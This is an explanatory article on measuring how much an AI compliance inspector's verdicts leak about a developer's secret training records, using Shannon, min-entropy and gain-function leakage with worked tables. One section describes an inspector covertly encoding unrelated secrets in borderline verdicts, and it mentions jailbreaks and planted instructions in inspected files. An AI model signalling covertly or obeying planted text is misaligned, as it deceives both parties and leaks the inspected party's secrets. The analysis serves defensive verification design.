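# Quantitative information flow: measuring and bounding what an automated verifier reveals

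## How an inspector's answers reveal secrets

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures how much a system's outputs reveal about its secret inputs. Its older applications include programs that handle passwords, networks that hide who is talking to whom, and cryptographic hardware whose running time or power use reveals part of a key. The same mathematics applies to an automated verifier, a machine that reads one party's secrets and reports to another party whether a rule was kept. Because each report depends on the secrets, it reveals something about them. This is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

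### The case and its three roles

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the size of AI training runs. An AI model reads the training records of a developer in one state and tells the other state whether the developer stayed under the limit. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes a similar system in which an AI would screen a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and might output only findings relevant to compliance.

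The AI model is the inspector. The inspected party is the developer, together with the state that hosts it. The rival state is the receiving party, which asks the questions and gets the verdicts. A cautious analysis assumes that it is trying to learn the secrets. A verdict is one answer from a list fixed in advance. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) has a language model inspect private code and answer True, False, Unsure or Error. The transcript is everything the receiving party observes over all its queries.

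The inspected party wants to protect its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines confidentiality as keeping sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorised access. The receiving party wants to protect the truth of the verdict, since changing a False to a True would defeat the purpose of the inspection. The inspector needs no secrets of its own, but both sides need its integrity, and both can attack it. A developer can plant instructions in the files the model reads, and a rival can write questions designed to extract more information than the model should reveal. Rowstron considers both attacks.

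### Noninterference

Under the strictest standard of secrecy, the verdicts would not depend on the records at all. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call this noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group sees. To test this, they remove the first group's commands from the machine's history and run it again. The second group's outputs must stay the same. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* restates the idea for a program with one secret input and one public output. The output must be independent of the secret, so that an observer can deduce nothing about the secret.

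Noninterference would require the inspector to return the same verdict on the records of a developer that kept to the limit as on the records of one that broke it. If the inspector is partly random, each verdict would need the same probability in both cases. Such an inspector would reveal nothing secret, but it would be useless. Smith makes the same point with simpler systems. An election has to publish a tally that depends on the secret votes, and a password checker that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the guess is not the password.

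This problem arose earlier in nuclear arms control, where equipment called an information barrier measures a warhead and shows the visiting monitor only an agreed result. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues write the ideal as p(X|Y) = p(X), where X is the fact to protect and Y is the signal, meaning that seeing Y does not change the probabilities of X. This equation defines statistical independence, so it holds exactly only if the signal is unrelated to the protected fact. Reinhardt and colleagues call this the central dilemma of barrier design.

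Requiring noninterference for everything in the records except compliance itself rarely works, because compliance is correlated with the rest. When the answer is True, the rival learns that the largest run was below the limit, and so learns something about the developer's chips, its budget and perhaps the strength of its next model. Goguen and Meseguer call the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information the aggregation problem, and they expressly leave it aside. The quantitative theory addresses it by allowing some leakage and measuring how much there is.

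### The channel table

To measure leakage, one describes the inspector only by how its outputs depend on the secret. This description, called the channel, is a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible output. Each cell gives the probability of that output given that secret, so each row sums to 1.

Suppose the secret is the size of the developer's largest training run, which is either small, medium, large or over. The first three are legal, and over is above the limit. The inspector's verdict is either True, meaning the developer kept the rule, or False. If an inspector never errs, every verdict probability in its table is one or zero. A second inspector sometimes errs, more often when a legal run is close to the limit.

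| Secret | Exact: True | Exact: False | Noisy: True | Noisy: False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| medium | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| large | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| over | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The exact inspector sorts the four secrets into two classes, {small, medium, large} and {over}. As Smith explains, an observer of a deterministic program learns only which class the secret belongs to. Noninterference holds if there is only one class, and the program leaks everything if every secret has its own class. A program that copies the last 5 bits of a 32-bit number to its output falls between these extremes, with 32 classes of 2²⁷ numbers each. Smith cautiously assumes that the observer can always work out which secrets are in a class, although in practice the computation might be too hard.

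Every secret can produce either verdict from the noisy inspector, so the verdicts no longer divide the secrets into separate groups. Noninterference is still easy to recognise, because it means that all the rows are identical.

### The prior, and what one verdict does to it

How much the rival learns also depends on its prior, the probabilities it assigns to the possible secrets before it sees any output. Suppose the rival thinks a violation is unlikely and assigns probabilities of 0.4 to small, 0.3 to medium, 0.2 to large and 0.1 to over.

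Bayes' rule turns the prior into updated probabilities once a verdict arrives:

P(secret | verdict) = P(verdict | secret) × P(secret) / P(verdict)

When the noisy inspector returns False, we multiply each entry in its False column by the prior for that row. This gives 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 for small, 0.03 for medium, 0.06 for large and 0.08 for over. These products add up to 0.19, the overall probability of seeing False. Dividing each product by 0.19 gives the updated probabilities. The other columns work the same way.

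| Secret | Prior | After exact True | After exact False | After noisy True | After noisy False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| medium | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| large | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| over | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

With the exact inspector, a True rules out "over" and leaves the other three sizes in their old proportions of 4 to 3 to 2. The rival learns that the developer complied but can't tell one legal size from another any better than before. The noisy inspector is worse at identifying violations, since a False now leaves the rival less than half sure that one occurred. Yet it also reveals information about the legal sizes, which the exact inspector does not. The rival began by thinking a small run twice as likely as a large one, and after a False it thinks a large run three times as likely as a small one. Noise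 protects a secret only if it is designed to, and this inspector's errors depend on the secret, so they carry information about it, including distinctions that the rule does not make.

The prior describes what the receiving party believes, which may be wrong. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, argue that defining leakage as reduced uncertainty is inadequate when an attacker has mistaken beliefs, and they measure the accuracy of those beliefs instead. Reinhardt and colleagues point out a more practical problem for the inspected party, which is that it cannot know what its rival believes. It can either guess the prior or look for the one that would make the leakage worst, and Reinhardt and colleagues choose the worst case.

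In a worked example by Reinhardt and colleagues, a container is in one of six states: empty, holding one of two genuine items, or holding one of three fakes. The host wants to hide whether the second isotope in a genuine item is cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The monitor sees only "Valid" or "Invalid". But if the monitor's spies have already narrowed the possibilities to the genuine cobalt item and the fake yttrium one, and the detector works well, "Valid" means cobalt. For one setting of their simulated barrier, Reinhardt and colleagues find that the display can reveal nearly 0.8 of the 1 bit there is to know about the isotope.

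### Three sources of leakage

The device reveals the isotope in that case even though it does exactly what both sides agreed, because the agreed answer itself contains that information. A more honest inspector would not prevent this leak. The parties can reduce it only by agreeing on a different or vaguer question, which usually gives the receiving party less of the information it wanted.

An honest inspector can also reveal secrets when the receiving party chooses the questions, each of which has its own channel table. Suppose the rival wants the exact size of the training run. It could ask whether the size equals a particular number, as one tries a password, and the answers to k such questions can separate the possible sizes into at most k + 1 classes. Or it could ask whether the size is above some number and halve the range each time. Smith compares these two strategies and notes that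 k comparisons can produce 2ᵏ classes. Ten questions give 11 classes by the password method and 1,024 by halving. If the rival may ask anything, its questions need not concern the rule being checked. Rowstron gives the example of asking whether each bit of a secret key is 1, which reveals a key of L bits in L questions.

The remaining source is an inspector that uses its answers to signal something else, a possibility that also comes from arms control. In 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that the messages needed digital signatures which the Soviet side could verify and the American side could not forge, and that such signatures turned out to have room for a second, undetectable message.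 *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a one-bit version. The sender holds two secret keys, which encrypt the agreed message into different ciphertexts, and the public key decrypts both to the same message. The host decrypts the ciphertext, finds the message it expected and lets the ciphertext through. The intended receiver, who knows both keys, checks which one the sender used and reads that choice as a 0 or a 1.

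An AI inspector can leak secrets through its verdicts without cryptography. Some records will leave compliance debatable enough that a reviewer would accept either True or Unsure. In those cases, an inspector could answer True if the developer uses a certain unpublished training method and Unsure if it does not. Each verdict would survive review by itself, but a series of them could reveal a good deal. The rival might have tampered with the model in advance, or might trigger the behaviour through the wording of a question. Scher's list of difficulties in AI code review includes making sure that the reviewing models cannot be jailbroken (talked out of their restrictions) and are not trying to sabotage verification.

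A channel table can describe all three kinds of leak. The agreed answer leaks information through the table that both parties expect. The receiving party can choose among tables by asking clever questions. A signalling inspector's true table differs from the one everybody assumes, and in this case it matters whether anyone can discover the true one.

### What makes an inspector opaque

A reader can write down the table for a one-line program, such as the one that copies 5 bits, from its code. Engineers can measure the table for a nuclear detector with six possible inputs. At present nobody can do either for an AI model that reads training records, and this is what "opaque" means here. A model can be opaque in this sense even if its weights are public. One of Rowstron's two modes uses an open-weight model, so both sides could inspect every parameter. They could also run the model on any set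 of records they liked and so estimate one row of the table at a time. But the table needs a row for every set of records the developer might hold, and reading the weights does not supply the missing rows.

It can also be unclear what the table ought to be. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using machine learning models as trusted intermediaries between parties with private data. It concedes that the privacy and correctness of such arrangements rest on heuristic assumptions, whereas cryptography has proofs. It suggests that this is partly inherent, because instructions in ordinary language may not correspond to any precise mathematical function against which the model's behaviour could be proved correct.

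So a guarantee about an opaque inspector has to hold for every table the inspector might have. In the small example, with four secrets and two verdicts, there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic tables and infinitely many noisy ones. One of the 16 gives True for small and large and False for medium and over. An inspector with that table would be useless for inspection but would reveal quite a lot about the secret.

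### The parts of a leakage certificate

A figure such as "1 bit" guarantees nothing unless one knows what it refers to, so a leakage certificate should specify the secret, the observer, the outputs, the measure, the number of bits and the assumptions. In the running case, the certificate might state that a rival state that sees only one verdict, True or False, gains at most 1 bit of min-entropy leakage about the size of the developer's largest training run, whatever it believed before. It would also state the assumption that a checked component outside the inspector blocks every other output. Min-entropy leakage measures how much the outputs increase the chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. A bound of 1 bit means that the verdict at most doubles that chance, averaged over the verdicts.

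Changing any of these parts can change how much the guarantee protects. If the secret is whether the developer used a particular method, and the rival thinks either answer equally likely, the whole secret is only 1 bit. If the observer is two states that pool their verdicts, a leakage figure for one of them is too low. The list of outputs has to cover everything the observer can see, which may include how long the inspector took to answer. The choice of measure matters because a system can do well on the average loss of uncertainty but badly on the chance that the observer guesses right, or the reverse.

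The assumptions need the most scrutiny. Reinhardt and colleagues require the parties to specify the protected information, the shared information, a model of how the two are related, and the device's measured performance. The host and monitor could measure that performance together on test objects that are not secret. But they cannot measure an opaque inspector's performance on every record it might read. The inspector's certificate must therefore either assume something about its behaviour, which the inspected party must take on trust, or rest on a bound that needs no such assumption.

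## Shannon leakage: the average loss of uncertainty

Shannon leakage is the average fall in the receiving party's uncertainty about the secret after it learns the verdict. It is the oldest measure that a leakage certificate could use, and it comes from communication engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured how much information gets through a noisy line by comparing the receiver's uncertainty about the message before and after the signal arrives. For an inspector, the secret corresponds to the message and the verdict to the signal.

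### Entropy and mutual information

Uncertainty here means expected surprise. An event of probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits. A certain event has none, heads on a fair coin has 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event has about 10. The entropy of a secret X is the average surprisal over its possible values:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Entropy is zero when the rival already knows the secret. It is largest, at log₂ n, when all n values are equally likely. In the running example, the rival assigns the four run sizes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 1.85 bits, a little below the 2 bits it would be if the four sizes were equally likely.

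Each verdict y leaves the rival with updated probabilities, and these have an entropy of their own. Conditional entropy is the average of those entropies, weighted by how often each verdict occurs:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y)

The exact inspector returns True 90% of the time, and that verdict leaves three legal sizes with an entropy of 1.53 bits. False leaves no uncertainty, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 1.53, or 1.38 bits. A single verdict can leave an observer more uncertain than before, but Shannon showed that the average uncertainty after a verdict is never higher than the uncertainty before it.

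Mutual information, which is the Shannon leakage, is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the exact inspector this is 1.85 − 1.38 = 0.47 bits.

### The entropy of the verdict

Mutual information is symmetric, so H(Y) − H(Y|X) gives the same number. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the verdict for someone who already knows the secret. If the inspector is deterministic, that uncertainty is zero, so the leakage is H(Y), the entropy of the verdict. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2007) prove this for deterministic programs in *A static analysis for quantifying information flow in a simple imperative language*. The exact inspector's verdicts have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which again gives 0.47 bits. Calculating H(Y) requires only the frequency of each verdict, not updated probabilities for the secrets.

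Leakage does not always equal output entropy when an inspector makes random choices. Clark and colleagues give the example of a program that sets its output by tossing a coin, so the output has an entropy of 1 bit but reveals nothing. In the running example, the noisy inspector's verdicts have an entropy of 0.70 bits, of which 0.50 is the inspector's own randomness, so it leaks 0.20 bits. Since H(Y|X) is never negative, output entropy is still an upper bound on the leakage of any inspector.

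By this measure the noisy inspector leaks 0.20 bits, less than half of the exact inspector's 0.47. But about 0.05 of those 0.20 bits concern which legal size the run had, while everything the exact inspector leaks concerns compliance. The total does not separate the bits the parties agreed to reveal from the others. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (Ngo and Huisman, 2013) makes explicit the assumption that a system leaking the last 9 bits of a secret is exactly as dangerous as one leaking the first 9.

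Leakage also depends on what else the observer knows. Suppose an inspector combines one secret bit with a random key bit and returns True if the two differ. The verdict is independent of the secret for anyone without the key, so the leakage to them is zero, but the leakage to a rival that holds the key is a full bit. Clark and colleagues use this example to argue that one must condition on the observer's prior knowledge, Z, by replacing I(X;Y) with I(X;Y|Z). An inspector that sends secrets in code would pass a certification that leaves out Z.

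### A verdict that rarely reads "violation"

Take a deterministic inspector that returns "violation" 1% of the time and "no violation" otherwise. The rare verdict has a surprisal of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the common one a surprisal of 0.0145 bits. The leakage is therefore

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.081 bits

An inspector whose verdicts split evenly would leak 1 bit, about twelve times as much. Average leakage is low when violations are rare, but the 0.081-bit figure is only as reliable as the 1% violation rate used to calculate it.

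That 1% depends partly on the receiving party's prior. A rival that thinks a violation is as likely as not learns a full bit from the same exact inspector. Clark and colleagues show how much the prior can change the leakage, using a login program that allows one attempt at an eight-character password. The program leaks just over 0.54 bits to an attacker who knows that the password is one of eight colour words. It leaks about 0.006 bits if the attacker knows only that some users pick dictionary words, and less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits if all passwords are equally likely. They recommend choosing a distribution that reasonably models the attacker's uncertainty, but concede that there is no simple way to do so.

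The 1% alarm rate also depends on how the inspector behaves. A thousand trial inspections with ten alarms would show only how the model behaved on those sets of records. If its verdicts later signal some other fact that is true of half of all developers, they split evenly and each can carry a whole bit. A hundred verdicts could then carry 100 bits, rather than the 8 or so stated in the certificate. The low figure therefore holds only if something enforces the rate, such as an outside component that limits the number of alarms. Without that, the safe figure for a two-way verdict is its maximum, 1 bit.

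### The early case for mutual information

Clark and colleagues regard mutual information as the natural measure of flow because it directly expresses the idea of information shared by input and output. They refined an earlier proposal by Dorothy Denning, who compared the uncertainty about one variable given another before and after a program runs, and counted any drop as flow. Her formula left out the observer's memory. Suppose an observer has seen the absolute value of a number between −16 and 15, and a program then overwrites that value with the number's sign. By Denning's formula, uncertainty about the number rises from about 1 bit to 4, so nothing has flowed. But an observer who remembers the absolute value now knows the number exactly. Clark and colleagues also condition on the earlier observation, which gives the correct flow of about 1 bit.

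The corrected measure also agrees with noninterference, the older qualitative standard. For deterministic programs, Clark and colleagues prove that leakage is zero exactly when noninterference holds, provided every possible secret has nonzero probability. They credit Jonathan Millen with the first result of this kind.

A mathematical argument also supports entropy. Shannon proved that it is the only measure, up to the unit of measurement, that varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and gives the same total when one choice is split into two successive ones. Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, cites a similar uniqueness theorem by Nakamura for measures on the ways a deterministic program can sort secrets into classes. Shannon put little weight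 on his own theorem, writing that it lent his definitions some plausibility but that their real justification would lie in their implications.

### Smith's two programs

In 2009 Smith described mutual information as the emerging consensus measure of leakage and criticized it for its implications. *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of Aarhus University course slides built around his paper, lists two sanity checks for a leakage measure. The measure should be zero when noninterference holds, and its other values should be proportional to their actual significance for security. Shannon leakage passes the first check, but Smith's examples are meant to show that it fails the second.

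Both of his programs read a secret of 8k bits, with all 2⁸ᵏ values equally likely. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last k + 1 bits. Both are deterministic, so the leakage of each is the entropy of its output.

The first program prints 1 with probability 7/8. There is no ambiguity in this, since 1 is not itself divisible by 8. The remaining 1/8 is spread over 2⁸ᵏ⁻³ multiples of 8, each with probability 2⁻⁸ᵏ and so a surprisal of 8k bits. The entropy is

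(7/8) × log₂(8/7) + (1/8) × 8k ≈ 0.169 + k

The second program has 2ᵏ⁺¹ equally likely outputs, so it leaks k + 1 bits. With k = 8, the secret has 64 bits, of which the first program leaks 8.17 and the second leaks 9.

Before either program runs, the rival's chance of guessing the secret in one try is 2⁻⁶⁴. Seeing the first program's output raises that chance to almost exactly 1/8. The program prints the secret one time in eight, and otherwise the rival must choose among 7 × 2⁶¹ equally likely numbers, which adds only 2⁻⁶⁴ to the overall chance. The second program always leaves 55 bits unknown, so the chance after seeing its output is 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion.

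| With k = 8 | Prints multiples of 8 | Prints last 9 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Average uncertainty left | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
| Chance of a correct guess | 1/8 | 2⁻⁵⁵ |
| Average number of guesses needed | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The program with the lower Shannon leakage is much more dangerous to a secret that the rival needs to guess only once. The uncertainty of 55.83 bits is an average of two very different cases, since the rival has either no uncertainty or 63.8 bits of it. The same averaging affects the last row of the table.

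Malacaria replied that the example depends on a fixed, uniform prior, and questioned whether an analysis of code should rest on something outside the code. He compared deterministic programs over all priors at once, and showed that Shannon leakage and the chance of a correct guess then order programs the same way. On either measure, one program scores at least as high as another under every prior exactly when it sorts the secrets into the same classes as the other or splits those classes further.

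The theorem is sound, but it does not rank Smith's pair, because neither program's classes are a finer version of the other's. If the rival knows that the secret is a multiple of 8, the first program leaks all 61 remaining bits and the second leaks 6. If the rival knows that it is not a multiple of 8, the first leaks nothing and the second leaks about 8.8 bits. In any case, an inspected party has to decide whether a particular inspector is safe enough, and ranking two inspectors does not answer that question.

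A better defence of Shannon leakage is that min-entropy leakage, the guessing measure Smith proposed to replace it, can also miss important differences. Ngo and Huisman compare a single password check with a single question that halves the range of possible secrets. When all secrets are equally likely, min-entropy leakage is 1 bit for both, because each doubles the average chance of a correct guess. Shannon leakage is 1 bit for the halving question but almost zero for the password check on a large secret, which reflects how much faster halving narrows the search.

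### What a Shannon bound does guarantee

Shannon proved that no code can describe the outcomes of a source in fewer binary digits on average than its entropy, and that codes for long runs of outcomes can come arbitrarily close to that limit. In his example, a source that produces four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits, and the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 use exactly 1.75 digits per letter on average. Conditional entropy is likewise the average amount of extra information somebody would have to send the rival to complete its knowledge of the secret. Shannon leakage is how much the verdict reduces that average.

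Entropy also sets a lower bound on the work of a rival that tries one value after another. Massey (1994) shows in *Guessing and Entropy* that if a secret has an entropy H of at least 2 bits, finding it takes at least 2ᴴ/4 + 1 guesses on average. Entropy gives no useful upper bound, since a secret with almost no entropy can still take arbitrarily many guesses on average. Even when the average is huge, the rival can have a good chance of guessing the secret on the first try, as Smith's first program shows.

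Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, deals with that first try. Suppose the secret has N possible values and the rival's best guess is wrong with probability Pₑ. One can resolve the rival's remaining uncertainty in two steps, by first saying whether the guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit, and then, if it was wrong, saying which of the other N − 1 values is correct. So H(X|Y) is at most 1 + Pₑ log₂(N − 1), which rearranges to

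Pₑ ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂(N − 1)

When all values are equally likely, this caps the rival's chance of success at roughly (leakage + 1) / log₂ N. For Smith's two programs, the caps are 14.3% and 15.6%. The rival's actual chance against the first program is 12.5%, close to the cap, so Smith concludes that the inequality can't be made much tighter in general. For the second program, the cap is too high by a factor of several quadrillion. If an inspector leaks nothing about a 64-bit secret, the cap is still 1 in 64.

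Fano's inequality is more useful when the rival needs to recover a large secret reliably. If a secret consists of 1,000 random bits and the Shannon leakage from the verdicts is at most 99 bits, the rival recovers the whole secret at most 10% of the time. Shannon leakage is also the right measure when harm grows with the volume of information lost. For example, a developer with a long archive of experiment log entries of about equal value might reasonably limit the average number of bits that inspections reveal per year.

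Mutual information can understate the threat from a rival that can profit from an unreliable guess. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, compare it with maximal leakage, which measures the most that an output can improve an observer's guesses about a secret. They find that keeping mutual information small is a weaker requirement than keeping maximal leakage small. Shannon's theory concerns messages that must arrive with almost no errors, but a spy can often use information that is much less reliable. If the secret is a 64-bit key that unlocks the developer's model weights, a rival with a one-in-eight chance of guessing it has good reason to try, and the developer could not have seen that danger from a certificate of 8.17 bits.

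## Min-entropy leakage and gain functions: the chance of a correct guess

Min-entropy leakage, Smith's replacement for Shannon leakage, compares the rival's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after the verdict.

### Vulnerability before and after the verdict

The vulnerability of a secret is the probability that the rival guesses it correctly in one try. Before the verdict the best guess is simply the most probable value, so

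V = max_x π(x)

where π(x) is the prior probability of x. After a verdict, the best guess is the value with the highest updated probability. The vulnerability after the verdict is the average of those highest probabilities, weighted by how often each verdict occurs. The weights cancel the division in Bayes' rule, which leaves

V′ = Σ_y max_x π(x) C(x,y)

where C(x,y) is the channel table's entry for secret x and verdict y. To calculate V′, one multiplies each row of the table by its prior, takes the largest number in each column and adds these up. Min-entropy leakage is log₂(V′/V). Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, notes that vulnerability is the complement of a quantity that statisticians call Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any guesser could achieve.

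In the running example, the rival's best guess before the verdict is "small", so V is 0.4. With the exact inspector, the largest entry is 0.4 in the True column and 0.1 in the False column. V′ is their sum, 0.5, and the leakage is log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits. With the noisy inspector, the largest entries are 0.38 and 0.08, so V′ is 0.46 and the leakage is 0.20 bits.

Min-entropy is −log₂ V, and the leakage is how much it falls. V′ averages the probabilities before the logarithm is taken, and this order affects the result. Suppose the rival gives one value a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over 1,024 others, and the verdict reveals only whether the secret is that first value. The rival starts with a min-entropy of 1 bit and ends with 0 bits half the time and 10 bits the other half. Averaging the logarithms would give 5 bits, and so a leakage of −4 bits. Averaging the probabilities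 gives a V′ just above 1/2 and a leakage just above zero.

If all n secrets are equally likely and the program is deterministic, each possible output adds exactly 1/n to V′. V is also 1/n, so V′/V is the number of possible outputs. Of Smith's two programs, the one that prints multiples of 8 has 2⁸ᵏ⁻³ + 1 outputs and leaks about 8k − 3 bits, while the one that prints the last k + 1 bits leaks exactly k + 1. With k = 8, the min-entropy leakage is 61 and 9 bits, compared with Shannon leakage of 8.17 and 9.

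Because min-entropy leakage is based on a ratio, the same number of bits can represent very different risks. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, analyze a login check for a password with four equally likely values. The check raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit of min-entropy leakage and 0.81 bits of Shannon leakage. A check on a password with a billion equally likely values also leaks 1 bit of min-entropy, but it only raises the chance from one in a billion to two in a billion. Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, note that one can instead use the difference V′ − V, which cryptographers call the attacker's advantage. This difference is 0.25 for the first check and one in a billion for the second. A certificate in bits should therefore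 also state the vulnerability the developer started with.

### A useful verdict with zero leakage

Now suppose the secret is only whether the developer complied. The rival is 90% sure that it did, and the inspector's verdict is right 80% of the time whether or not it complied. Multiplying each row by its prior gives the following table.

| Secret | Verdict True | Verdict False |
|---|---|---|
| complied | 0.72 | 0.18 |
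| violated | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The larger number in each column is for "complied", so V′ is 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90. This is the same as V, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. The Shannon leakage is about 0.105 bits.

The rival learns something from the verdict, since its probability of a violation rises from 10% to 31% after a False and falls to under 3% after a True. But 31% is still less than half, so a rival that has to give one answer guesses "no violation" whatever the verdict. Under this prior, the leakage stays at zero for any accuracy from 50% to 90%. The rival would change its guess only if the inspector were more accurate than that.

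Zero leakage is therefore a weaker condition than noninterference. *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014), a set of lecture slides, states that min-entropy leakage is zero if all the rows of the channel table are the same, but that the converse fails. Verdicts that each leak nothing on their own can also leak information together. If a second inspector is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the first one's, two False verdicts together put the probability of a violation at 64%. The rival then changes its guess, so the pair of verdicts leaks 0.04 bits.

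### Gain functions

The zero is correct for a rival whose only aim is to name the right answer. Few real rivals are like that. One might send its own inspectors on a 31% suspicion, and another might be content with half of a key. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, handle such cases by letting the analyst specify what each guess is worth. A gain function g(w,x) is a table giving the value to the attacker of guess w when the secret is x. Vulnerability becomes the expected gain from the best guess:

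V_g = max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w,x)

V_g′ = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) C(x,y) g(w,x)

The g-leakage is log₂(V_g′/V_g). If a correct guess is worth 1 and every other guess 0, these formulas reduce to ordinary vulnerability and min-entropy leakage.

A "guess" here can be any action. Suppose the rival can either demand a visit to the developer's data centre or do nothing. A visit is worth 1 if there was a violation and 0 if there was not. Doing nothing is worth 0.25 either way because it saves the cost of a visit. Before the verdict, the rival does best by doing nothing. After a verdict of False, a visit has an expected value of 0.31, so the rival demands one. Its expected gain, averaged over both verdicts, rises from 0.25 to 0.265, so the inspector with zero min-entropy leakage has a g-leakage of 0.08 bits.

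*Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) gives gain functions for several other aims. For a rival with three tries, a guess is a set of three values, worth 1 if the secret is among them. If the rival only needs to be close, the gain can shrink with the distance between the guess and the truth. For example, if a secret laboratory is in one of four corners of a region, the best guess may be the centre, even though the laboratory is certainly not there. A rival interested in one property of the secret gets the full gain for any guess that gets that property right.

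Their most instructive example is a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program picks a user at random and prints that user's name and password. An attacker who wants the entire database gains 10 bits out of 10,000, which looks negligible. One who wants a particular user's password gains 1.016 bits out of 10. One who would accept any user's password gains all 10 bits, since the program always prints one. Similarly, if a careless output reveals one of a developer's thousand trade secrets, the measured leakage can range from negligible to total, depending on which secrets the attacker wants.

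Gain functions can also distinguish programs that min-entropy leakage treats as equal. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues compare a program that reveals the whole secret one time in eight with one that always reveals all but the last three bits. The chance of a correct guess is about 1/8 for both. With three tries, the chance rises to 3/8 against the second program but barely changes against the first. The order reverses if wrong guesses are penalized. For example, a correct guess might be worth 1, a wrong one 0 and no guess 0.5. The second program then never gives the rival good enough odds to guess, so it leaks nothing by this measure. Against the first, the rival guesses only when it has seen the secret, which raises its expected gain from 0.5 to 0.56. A rival that would set off an alarm by trying a wrong key faces roughly these payoffs.

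Shannon entropy fits the same scheme if one counts losses instead of gains. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) describes the corresponding attacker, who guesses by assigning a probability to each possible secret and whose loss is the surprisal of the true secret under those probabilities. Weather forecasts might be scored this way, but it is an odd way to model an attacker.

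### A rival that wants a rough figure

Suppose the rival wants to know roughly how much compute the developer's largest training run used. Guessing the exact size is worth 1, and guessing a neighbouring size is worth half.

| Guess | small | medium | large | over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| medium | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| large | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| over | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

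With the usual prior of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, guessing "small" has an expected gain of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Guessing "medium" has a higher expected gain, 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.60, although a small run is more likely than a medium one.

An inspector with a stricter limit returns True for small and medium runs and False for the other two. In the True column the best guess is "small", which contributes 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. In the False column it is "large", which contributes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The expected gain after the verdict is 0.80, so the g-leakage is log₂(0.80/0.60), or 0.42 bits. The table below gives the same calculation for the two inspectors of the running example and for the useless one, which returns True for small and large runs and False for the other two.

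| Inspector | Leakage, exact guess | Leakage, rough guess |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.32 bits | 0.22 bits |
| Noisy | 0.20 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Lower limit | 0.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| True for small and large | 0.81 bits | 0.22 bits |

The last inspector leaks the most to a rival that needs the exact size. To a rival that wants a rough figure, it leaks only about half as much as the lower-limit inspector, because its verdicts separate neighbouring sizes and group distant ones together.

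Unlike a total in Shannon bits, a gain function can also exclude whatever the parties agreed to reveal. Suppose the rival cares only whether a legal run was small or large, and values a correct "large" at 1, a correct "small" at 0.5 and everything else at 0. The exact inspector then leaks nothing, since a True leaves the relative probabilities of the legal sizes unchanged and a False rules out all of them. The noisy inspector, which looked safer on each of the other measures so far, raises the expected gain from 0.20 to 0.25, a leakage of 0.32 bits.

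Either inspector can leak more than the other because neither's verdicts can be produced from the other's. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a theorem under which one channel leaks no more than another, for every prior and every gain function, if and only if someone who saw only the second channel's output could generate the first's from it, perhaps with added randomness. They had conjectured the difficult half in 2012, and McIver and colleagues completed the proof. The theorem extends Malacaria's comparison of deterministic inspectors, where the safer program merges the other's classes, to noisy ones.

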